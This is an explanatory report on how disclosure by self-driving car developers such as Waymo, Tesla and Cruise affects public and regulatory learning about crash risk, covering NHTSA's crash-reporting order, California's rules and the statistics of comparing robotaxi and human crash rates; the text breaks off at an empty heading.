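# Does developer secrecy help or hurt public learning about AI safety? Evidence from self-driving cars

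## Self-driving programs, publicity and disclosure

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Google started the best-known early project in 2009, and dozens of companies in the United States, China and Europe have since tested such cars on public streets. As of late 2026, a few companies carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The companies differ widely in what they tell outsiders. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, publishes mileage and crash figures that anyone can download. Tesla asked the federal road safety regulator to keep its accounts of its robotaxi crashes confidential. Apple worked on a car for about ten years and never announced one.

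Their choices offer evidence on whether other people learn less about an AI system's hazards, and whether more people get hurt, when its developer keeps safety information to itself. Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure from frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but nobody has had long to observe the effects.

Self-driving cars have a longer record. Rival developers have used AI systems for the same task on public roads, sometimes in the same city in the same week. Reporting rules differ between states and have changed over the years, so researchers can compare what became public under each set of rules. The harm can also be counted, because a collision leaves damage, often a police report and sometimes a hospital record. Human driving provides a baseline. The Congressional Research Service, in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger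 Vehicles* (2026), puts US traffic deaths in 2024 at an estimated 39,345. It also warns that researchers have not agreed on a method for judging how safe automated vehicles are, which limits what the counts can show.

### Levels of automation

Engineers and regulators classify driving technology using a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. Level 0 covers warnings and brief interventions, such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 system gives sustained help with one part of driving, such as keeping a set distance from the car ahead. A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. A Level 3 car, which buyers could first get in 2021, drives itself in limited conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car reaches the limits of those conditions. A Level 4 car needs no human within its set area and conditions. A Level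 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but no company has deployed one.

For crash records, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system provides driver assistance, and the human remains the driver. At Level 3 and above, the software does the whole driving task within its limits and is usually called an automated driving system (ADS).

Tesla sells its customers a Level 2 product under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and also runs a taxi service with an ADS, which causes a good deal of confusion. O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, reported that the company published its most detailed figures so far in November 2025, claiming about 5 million miles of driving before a major collision. Tesla also explains part of its method. It uses the record of manually driven Teslas to estimate how often the average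 American has a minor collision. These figures all concern private cars with an owner watching the road, so they do not show how a Tesla taxi performs with the driver's seat empty.

A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries passengers for hire. Companies usually begin with an employee on board, either a safety driver at the wheel or a safety monitor, who may sit elsewhere. According to TechSpot, the monitor in Tesla's early robotaxis rode in the front passenger seat, ready to step in if the system failed. Waymo counts "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver.

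A human may still be involved when a self-driving car's front seats are empty. In remote assistance, staff in a distant office give a stuck car advice, such as which way to go round an obstacle, while the software keeps driving. A remote operator, by contrast, drives the car from a distance. The difference matters in a crash, because the fault may lie with a person whom nobody at the scene could see. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted five interventions by remote operators in federal reports on Tesla crashes. Motorhead is a newsletter that persistently criticises Tesla, so its reading of those five cases deserves some caution.

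### Publicity and disclosure

Korosec (2017), in *Who Is Winning the Race to Build Self-Driving Cars?*, called the contest "a dual exercise in secrecy and bombastic theater". Firms were quick to announce their progress and slow to release data that anyone could use to check the announcements. Because a company can seek attention while withholding data, this section distinguishes publicity from disclosure. Publicity is the attention a program seeks or receives, whatever information it releases. Disclosure is the release of safety information that outsiders can check.

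Tesla's announcements in 2026 show how widely publicity and disclosure can differ. In July the company's AI chief told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim depends on what counts as "notable". On December 2 the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included miles with a supervisor on board or testing from before the paid service began.

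Waymo's data hub is also an advertisement, with a headline about making roads safer. But Waymo bases its figures on crash reports that the federal regulator publishes, and it lets researchers download each report's ID number and the category Waymo assigned it, so a skeptic can dispute particular entries.

The table places seven programs by both measures.

| | More checkable safety information | Little checkable safety information |
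|---|---|---|
| **Much attention** | Waymo since 2024 (downloadable crash and mileage data); Cruise until September 2023 (detailed test filings, some readiness to discuss data) | Tesla's robotaxis, June 2025 to October 2026 (crash accounts withheld, mileage left to estimates); Cruise from October 2023 (left a key fact out of its crash reports); Uber, 2016 to March 2018 (public rides, silence on data); Baidu since 2022 (ride totals without matching crash records) |
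| **Less attention** | Zoox since 2025 (open crash accounts, a smaller public profile) | Apple, 2017 to 2024 (an unannounced project, visible mainly through filings that California required) |

These placings are judgements, because nobody has measured attention on a common scale and "checkable" is a matter of degree. The case for putting Tesla on the right is fairly strong. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) described Tesla as the only operator to redact the entire narrative, the free-text account of what happened, in its crash reports. Waymo, Zoox, the trucking developer Aurora and the delivery-robot maker Nuro left theirs unredacted. When Fortune (2026) calculated a crash rate for Tesla's taxis that February, it had to rely on an estimate of how far they had driven.

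In October 2026, Tesla started publishing a weekly robotaxi safety report with mileage by city. The report fills the larger of the two gaps, but the December announcement suggests that Tesla's earlier practices continue.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is a weaker case. Its open crash narratives reach the public through a federal reporting order, so they may reflect the law more than a willingness to be open. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, may have been nearer the middle in its early years. Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the hardest to place because Chinese authorities publish nothing like the American crash database, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has had few crashes or just few public reports of them.

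Waymo's openness relative to other companies has also changed. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, a reporter asked the leading companies to discuss data and transparency on the record. According to Transport Topics' *Driverless Tech Companies Face Scrutiny Over Safety Transparency*, Uber, Waymo, Tesla and Lyft declined to provide an executive, while Zoox, General Motors and a smaller developer, Nutonomy, agreed to talk. A ranking by openness that spring would have put Waymo below Cruise.

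### Who receives the information

A company can share information with one audience and withhold it from another. Regulators, the public and rival developers want different things from a crash record and can use it in different ways.

Tesla's withheld narratives are the clearest example of information that the regulator can read in full but the public cannot see. The regulator can still open an investigation or press for a recall, but a university researcher cannot check whether it should have. Cruise's failure in October 2023 was different because the company misled regulators too.

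Companies also disclose information for other developers. In August 2019, Waymo released recordings from its cars' cameras and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance). Axios' *Why self-driving car companies are spilling their secrets* covered the release, which contained 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours, with 13 million hand-made labels marking objects such as pedestrians and vehicles. Outside engineers could use the data to train and test their own software, but it didn't show how often Waymo's cars crashed. A company can gain a reputation for being open about safety by sharing its technology, because people easily confuse the two kinds of openness.

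Safety information can also pass between developers without reaching the public. Karl Iagnemma, then Nutonomy's chief executive, thought that rivals should share data. He pointed Transport Topics to aviation, where airlines do so confidentially and investigators later make some of the data public. Alain Kornhauser, who headed Princeton's driverless-vehicle program, also thought that rivals should see the data, but he wanted much more of it made public. He argued that Uber should release all its sensor recordings and software logs from the seconds before the Arizona death, even if that revealed trade secrets, so that other companies could learn from it too.

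### What counts as learning

Whether secrecy "hurts" depends on what one measures, and three outcomes are worth keeping apart.

An incident rate is the number of crashes, injuries or other harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened, which for cars is usually measured in miles. Incident rates are the outcome that matters most to people on the road, but they are also the hardest to connect to openness, because a company with a good record has more reason to publish it. A low crash rate at an open company therefore does not show that openness lowered the rate.

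Rates also depend on what a company chooses to count. California requires companies with a testing permit to report "disengagements", the occasions when a test driver had to take over from the software. Waymo reported 124 over nearly 636,000 miles in 2016, or 0.20 per thousand miles, down from 0.80 the year before. The drop may well reflect rapid progress, but the reports followed no common standard. Korosec found that they ran from two pages to more than 34, and Waymo's head of technology said that the company set its own thresholds conservatively. A company with a laxer threshold could have reported a lower rate even if its car performed worse.

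Public knowledge is what people outside the company and the government can establish from evidence. One test is whether they can tell if a robotaxi is safer than a human driver. Waymo says that its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The disagreement is partly about which crashes and which trips to compare. Outsiders can at least investigate this for Waymo, because its miles and crash reports are public, but that month they had to guess how many miles Tesla's taxis had driven.

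The public sometimes learns without the developer's help. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that robotaxis in Austin were running without monitors in the car. Signs that the whole Austin service was running without them did not come until August, from Robotaxi Tracker, a community website whose creator described its observations to reporters. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 relayed the story in *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026).

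Regulatory learning means that a regulator finds out something about a hazard and changes a rule, permit, recall or data demand because of it. In the United States, the main regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. The states decide much of what happens on their own roads. A regulator can learn from a confidential file without the public knowing anything, and public knowledge can also grow without any rule changing.

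### From 2009 to late 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| 2015 | Tesla releases Autopilot, a driver assistance system |
| 2016 | General Motors buys Cruise; Uber offers rides in test cars in Pittsburgh; Google's project becomes Waymo |
| 2017 | Apple obtains a permit to test in California |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona |
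| 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a human driver to the public in Phoenix; Uber sells its self-driving unit |
| 2021 | NHTSA's Standing General Order obliges companies to report certain crashes |
| 2022 | Baidu begins charging for fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing |
| October 2023 | A Cruise car drags a pedestrian in San Francisco; California suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 2024 | Apple drops its car; Waymo opens its data hub; General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |
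| 2025 | Tesla starts a robotaxi service in Austin; Zoox starts one in Las Vegas |
| January 2026 | Tesla begins to remove safety monitors from some Austin cars |
| October 2026 | Tesla publishes its first robotaxi safety report |

The industry spent most of this period testing, and the great majority of its driverless miles are recent. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, including 50.7 million from April through June. In October it had about 4,000 cars and planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) reports that it operated in 15 US cities. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a monthly record, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But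 Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That count comes from the trip data that California's utilities regulator collects from robotaxi companies.

Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller and growing fast. It began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a monitor aboard (Bloomberg, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). By mid-October 2026 its cars were covering 558,000 miles a week without monitors. When its weekly total in Austin passed Waymo's, 438,000 miles to 406,000, Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert pointed out that the Waymo figure was an average from the spring, because Waymo publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends (*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). Across the country Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's highest weekly total. Lambert could make that correction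 only because both companies had by then published their mileage.

Baidu last gave a round figure in 2025, of more than 1,000 driverless cars worldwide, which is probably well out of date.

Even Waymo, the most open of these companies, did not publish the exact size of its fleets as of September, and journalists had tried to work out the city-by-city totals themselves (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Texas's public register of driverless vehicles fills part of the gap. In mid-November it listed 1,507 for Tesla and 1,321 for Waymo, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Registered cars may not yet be carrying passengers, however, and Tesla had added 201 of its vehicles in a single afternoon.

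## How a crash becomes a public record

Most of what the public knows about American robotaxi crashes comes from reports that the companies write themselves. NHTSA has required these reports since June 2021 under its Standing General Order. The agency wants early warning of defects so that it can decide which crashes to investigate. It also publishes the reports, but it did not design them for comparing companies, which explains many of the gaps in the public record. The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, and there are 106 of these according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

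Suppose a driverless taxi in San Francisco brakes sharply for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it. Several decisions determine whether an outsider ever reads about the collision, and the company makes most of them.

### From the collision to the report

The collision must first meet the definition of a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, covers any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A near miss with no impact does not have to be reported. The taxi is "involved" even if it touches nothing, as long as its braking or steering contributed to somebody else's collision. The automated system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact or during the crash, so a human taking over at the last moment does not remove the company's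 duty to report.

The deadline runs from the moment the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can be information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. A robotaxi operator usually knows at once, because its cars carry many sensors and send data back, but the maker of a driver assistance system may not. Consumer Reports (2026), drawing on a federal crash investigation, reported that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia only when investigators contacted it a month later. A low count of Level 2 crashes may therefore mean only that the manufacturer collects little data.

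Next the company decides how serious the crash was. It has five calendar days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". It has until the 15th of the following month to report a less serious crash involving an ADS, and must do so only if it reasonably expects more than $1,000 of property damage, or if its car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

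The San Francisco taxi was hit from behind. If nobody went to a hospital and the company expects repairs to cost $900, below the $1,000 reporting threshold, it files no report, even if its passenger went home with a sore neck. Probably few crashes go unreported for this reason, since bumpers full of sensors are expensive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, complained that damage from a small fender bender could easily exceed $1,000.

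NHTSA set these limits to filter out collisions in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. It has read thousands of reports since 2021 and thinks minor collisions seldom reveal a defect. That is reasonable for a single minor collision, but fifty similar ones could point to software that brakes without good reason. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022. After several such collisions, hard braking by Cruise's cars led to a federal investigation and a software recall.

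### The narrative and the right to withhold it

On the report form, the company enters the vehicle, the place and road conditions, what the car was doing before the crash, what it collided with, and whether police investigated. It then adds a narrative. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's late reports.

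The company may claim that three of its answers are confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the places and conditions it is built for), and the narrative. NHTSA allows no such claims for the rest of the form, reasoning that the public can get the same kind of facts from police and existing crash databases.

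To claim confidentiality, the company ticks a box beside the answer, and in the narrative it must also bracket the words it wants to protect. It then emails the agency's chief counsel a letter justifying the request. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the material stays confidential until the chief counsel rules. A properly filed claim therefore takes effect immediately, whatever its merits, and a slow decision favours the company. Tesla used this procedure to withhold whole narratives.

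The plastic bag in the San Francisco crash is likely to appear only in the narrative. Without the narrative, a reader would see that a car had run into the back of a taxi and would probably blame the driver behind.

### Publication and correction

NHTSA posts the reports as downloadable files every month. It removes personal information, the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and the day of the crash, leaving the month and year. Otherwise it reproduces what the company wrote. The agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints to find crashes that companies did not report, but it does not verify each report before publication. It argues that verification would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh. As a result, a first report may rest on an allegation that later proves wrong.

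If a company learns something new about a crash it reported under the five-day rule, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month. It has to update only certain answers, including the severity of injuries and the narrative, and does not have to look for further details. NHTSA expects updates to only about 4 percent of the five-day reports on ADS crashes. Companies have no regular duty to update monthly reports, although a company that finds an error should tell the agency. But if the taxi company learned a week later that an ambulance had taken the other driver to a hospital, the crash would count as serious, and the company would have five days from then to report it.

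One crash can fill several rows, because an update appears as a new version of the old report and a second company may report the same crash if it has different information. NHTSA adds a code that links reports of the same incident, but the code can be missing or wrong. Some companies have also labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2. Anyone who wants to count crashes has to clean the files first, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has done.

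### Changes to the federal order

NHTSA served the first version of its Standing General Order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies, on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A revision that August made no substantive changes. At the time, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update after ten days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023).

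A second revision took effect on May 15, 2023, and a third on June 16, 2025. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes the deadlines that applied between those dates.

| | 2023 version | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital visit, or pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Air bag deployment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
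| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | Same deadline, but only for ADS crashes |
| Any other ADS crash | Report every one, monthly | Report monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car struck something or crashed alone |
| Several companies with a duty to report | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Updates | At set intervals, even with nothing new | Only when new information arrives |
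| Month without a crash | Report anyway | No report |

The 2025 changes probably eliminated many useless reports, such as empty scheduled updates and duplicates that made crashes harder to count. NHTSA estimates that the order now requires 19,208 hours of work a year from the industry, down from 31,319. But the damage threshold also removed real collisions from the files, so a researcher who compares ADS crashes before and after June 2025 could mistake the rule change for an improvement in the cars.

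### California's reports and the trouble with disengagements

California had its own reporting system seven years before the federal order. Its first testing rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Testing Rules* (2014). A company with a testing permit had ten days to report any collision that caused death or even slight injury or property damage, on a form called OL 316 (California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*). It also had to file an annual report on how far its test cars had driven in autonomous mode and how often the system had disengaged.

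These duties applied to testing. Once a company had a deployment permit, which allowed it to run a commercial service, state rules no longer required it to send crash or disengagement reports to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies kept sending crash reports anyway, according to the Assembly's paper. Still, the legal duty was weakest for the companies that carried the most members of the public.

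The disengagement reports had a worse problem. California counted a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately, and the second condition let companies such as Waymo set their own thresholds. A driver who grabbed the wheel as a cyclist wobbled may have prevented a collision or may have just been nervous, and outsiders could not tell which from the published total.

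Two companies could test identical software over 10,000 miles each and report different takeover rates. One might tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, which they do 20 times, while the other tells its drivers to wait and see, and they take over five times. The second company's rate would look four times better, although its drivers accepted more risk. A company could also lower its rate by testing on quiet suburban roads, or raise it by moving to a harder neighbourhood where its engineers would learn more.

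California dropped the disengagement reports in the rules its DMV adopted on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies would instead report system failures, stalled cars and hard braking. Companies must also report their mileage monthly. The new reports were to begin in late August, 120 days after the rules took effect.

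A system failure report resembles the old disengagement report but covers less. A company must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the software from doing its part of the driving reliably. The California DMV requires this "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company must report a failure even if its simulations predict that no crash would have followed. The company still judges whether a malfunction caused the takeover, so some of the old report's weakness remains.

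Reports of stalled cars, which the rules call "immobilizations", should be harder for companies to slant. They cover driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and stay there until a person drives or retrieves them. The company must record how long each car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or sat on railroad tracks. Until now, the DMV learned of such cases only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper.

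The hard-braking reports are the most relevant to the imaginary crash in San Francisco. A company must report when its software slows a car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The report must also state what object the system identified as the reason for braking, and "no recognized object" is an allowed answer. This could expose a fault before anyone hits the car from behind. But the duty applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more and only to cars under a testing permit, so it doesn't cover a commercial robotaxi on a city street with a lower limit. However, when a company first applies for a deployment permit, it must submit a year of braking records from its testing (California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*).

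The new rules also change what California learns about crashes. Companies must now send the DMV the full federal crash report, whatever kind of permit they hold, and must keep doing so even if the federal government repeals its reporting order. The DMV can also ask for video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. NHTSA cannot give state governments the passages that a company has claimed as confidential, so receiving the full reports from companies will let California read narratives that its residents may not see. However, the state also adopted the federal reporting thresholds, so it no longer gets the reports of very minor collisions that companies used to file on form OL 316.

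Better data may be more useful to the DMV now that it can limit a company's fleet, hours or territory. Under the 2018 rules, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, which is a drastic response to a few stalled cars.

### Arizona and Texas

Companies that wanted to disclose less could test outside California. Arizona and Texas welcomed self-driving cars without requiring anything like California's annual mileage and disengagement reports, so for years a company could test in Phoenix or Austin and leave a much smaller public record than it would have in San Francisco.

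The federal order narrowed the difference because it applies in every state. By the Assembly's count, companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These totals cannot be used to rank the states by safety, because the order does not require companies to report the miles they drove in each state.

A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorization before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The state's public register lists vehicles but not their mileage or crashes. Texas still depends on NHTSA for much of that information, and its transportation department was among those that raised concerns in 2026 about access to the federal reports or their accuracy. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA replied that the state could download the same files as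 the public.

### What the federal order leaves out

The biggest omission is mileage. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its files alone. Several commenters wanted more data in 2026, but the agency declined to add mileage. It answered that the order was an early-warning mechanism and was not meant to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency can demand mileage from a company during an investigation, which may be enough for a regulator looking for a defect, but the public has to rely on whatever the company chooses to publish.

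The public record also leaves out near misses. Aviation has collected reports of them for decades because they are far more common than crashes and can reveal the same faults. NHTSA refused to require such reports because of the extra work for companies. Near misses are also harder to define than collisions, so companies might count them differently, as they have with disengagements in California.

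A robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nothing produces no federal crash report. California has addressed this since July 1, 2026, by letting police officers issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no set penalty. Officers don't have to send the DMV their own copy after a traffic stop, as they do in other circumstances, so the DMV may have to rely on the company to report it.

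The order also misses system shutdowns that end without a collision. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. These stops required a federal crash report only if there was a collision, although a stranded robotaxi can delay an ambulance.

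### The argument over renewal in 2026

A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies in this way, and the approval lasts three years. NHTSA asked to renew its approval in March 2026 and received 14 comments, most of them favourable.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) opposed continuing the order in its current form. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 crashes and allows two hours for each. The Alliance called this the wrong measure of the work, because carmakers must review every crash they hear about to find the ones they have to report. Its members sent the agency an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under a separate program from 2018 to 2022. Level 2 features were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so the work will grow.

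The Alliance is right about the hidden work, although its 18,000 claims also covered cars without driver assistance. Its proposals would have greatly reduced the public record. It wanted to end Level 2 reporting, drop ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and count a system as engaged only if it was on within five seconds of the crash instead of 30. It also objected that the data could not support valid comparisons without miles driven or vehicle numbers, but it did not propose that companies report either.

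Consumer Reports, the nonprofit product-testing organization, supported renewal and wanted the order to go further. It argued that accounts of crashes on public roads should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential", though it accepted that some technical details might be trade secrets. The Alliance's letter asked for no change to the confidentiality rules, which already suited companies that wanted to withhold their narratives.

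Consumer Reports also proposed requiring companies that can monitor their vehicles to find reportable crashes. The Ford crashes had exposed the need for this, because Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its driver assistance system but had not set up the program to send crash data. NHTSA answered that its definition of notice already covered information from any source. But a company can still avoid notice by not looking for crashes. The requirement would matter most for private cars, because robotaxi operators already monitor their fleets.

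In May, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the budget office to approve it for three more years. It retained Level 2 reporting because those reports had informed many investigations. It also kept the 30-second window, partly so that new reports would remain comparable with old ones. On confidentiality, it promised only to keep reviewing whether it could release more of the material companies had marked confidential.

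### AV STEP and the planned permanent rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA had also proposed a more ambitious exchange, called the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP. Companies could volunteer for closer federal oversight, which would require them to get independent assessments of their safety processes and to submit regular reports, some of them public. In return, they might obtain exemptions from vehicle standards written for human drivers.

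NHTSA withdrew the plan on June 26, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency expected "sparse participation". The Alliance had warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, instead wanted the program to be mandatory. By the time of the withdrawal, NHTSA had also made exemptions easier to get by other routes, so companies probably had little reason to accept new disclosure duties in exchange for one.

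A permanent crash-reporting rule is still on NHTSA's agenda. Before the 2025 changes, Honigman described a version of the plan that would have considered making companies report fleet numbers and miles driven. The proposed rule in the July 2026 federal agenda would now largely write the existing order into regulation, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work.

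The states' role is also unsettled. NHTSA wants national requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules, and the Alliance would support a national database only if states and cities could not demand separate reports. In mid-2026, Congress was considering several bills that could create a federal framework for self-driving vehicles (Inside Global Tech (2026)). California has protected its crash-reporting requirement against repeal of the federal order, but a federal law could still override it. Without a permanent rule, national reporting depends on an order that NHTSA can amend on its own and that expires in April 2028.

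## Crash counts, miles driven and crash rates

The federal files list crashes but not miles driven, so they cannot show which company is safer. A company with 20 crashes may have a better record than one with 10 if its cars have driven four times as far. Researchers therefore compare crash rates, usually in crashes per million miles.

Crash counts can mislead when a company's mileage is growing. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined Waymo's driverless crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. It found 16 crashes in 2023 that were serious enough to report to police, and 47 in 2024. The number nearly tripled, but Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million, so the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles to 1.18.

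### How much a small count can show

Even when the mileage is known, a rate calculated from a few crashes is uncertain, because chance has a large effect on small counts. Statisticians usually treat crashes as rare, independent events whose number follows a Poisson distribution. If a driver averages *m* crashes over some distance, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. For zero crashes this is e^(−*m*), so a driver who averages one crash over a given distance has about a 37 percent chance of covering it without a crash.

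The 95 percent confidence interval for an observed count is roughly the range of true averages that could plausibly have produced it. For two crashes, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. For 64 crashes, it runs from 49 to 82. Waymo shows that once the human comparison data cover more than 100 million miles, adding more barely narrows the interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the robotaxis' smaller count.

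The method assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. That's doubtful for a fleet in which every car runs the same software, because a single fault could cause several crashes in a week. The published intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

The crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also count the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 instead overstates the robotaxi crash rate relative to the human rate by a factor of about 1.8.

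### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, and the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers filed its own copies of Waymo's reports. Merging the duplicates left 977 incidents.

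The researchers then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also removed two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

Comparing these 736 crashes with human crashes would still have been unfair, because companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage, whereas about half of all human crashes are never reported to the police. So the three researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the car's costly sensors and well-known brand. At least two of them had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases where no two agreed. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. Counting the maybes, which raises the robotaxis' crash count, 159 crashes,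 or 22 percent, were serious enough to report.

A cross-check suggests these judgements were sensible. The federal records mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the "no" cases. If anything, the researchers probably counted too many robotaxi crashes as reportable.

Of the 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Ranking the companies by number of crashes would make Waymo look the least safe. It was also the only company whose crash rate the researchers could calculate, because no other company had published adequate mileage data. Waymo's cars had 64 of their crashes while driving about 50 million miles without a human driver, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. In the same four urban areas, human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million.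 Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human.

Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower than the human rate (a ratio of 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Its cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40 percent less often, though the interval for that estimate barely includes no difference.

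The study provides very little evidence about rarer events. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The federal files contained no deaths in Level 4 crashes. But human drivers in these areas were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so over Waymo's distance they would also have none about a third of the time.

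The result depends heavily on which crashes count. The study's tables allow three different calculations for the same Waymo cars and the same miles.

| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every usable report | 372 | 7.4 | 83 percent higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68 percent lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88 percent lower |

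The first row is a false comparison because it compares all robotaxi crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. This mistake is easy to make with the federal files, and it would make Waymo's good record look bad.

#### Austin and Cruise

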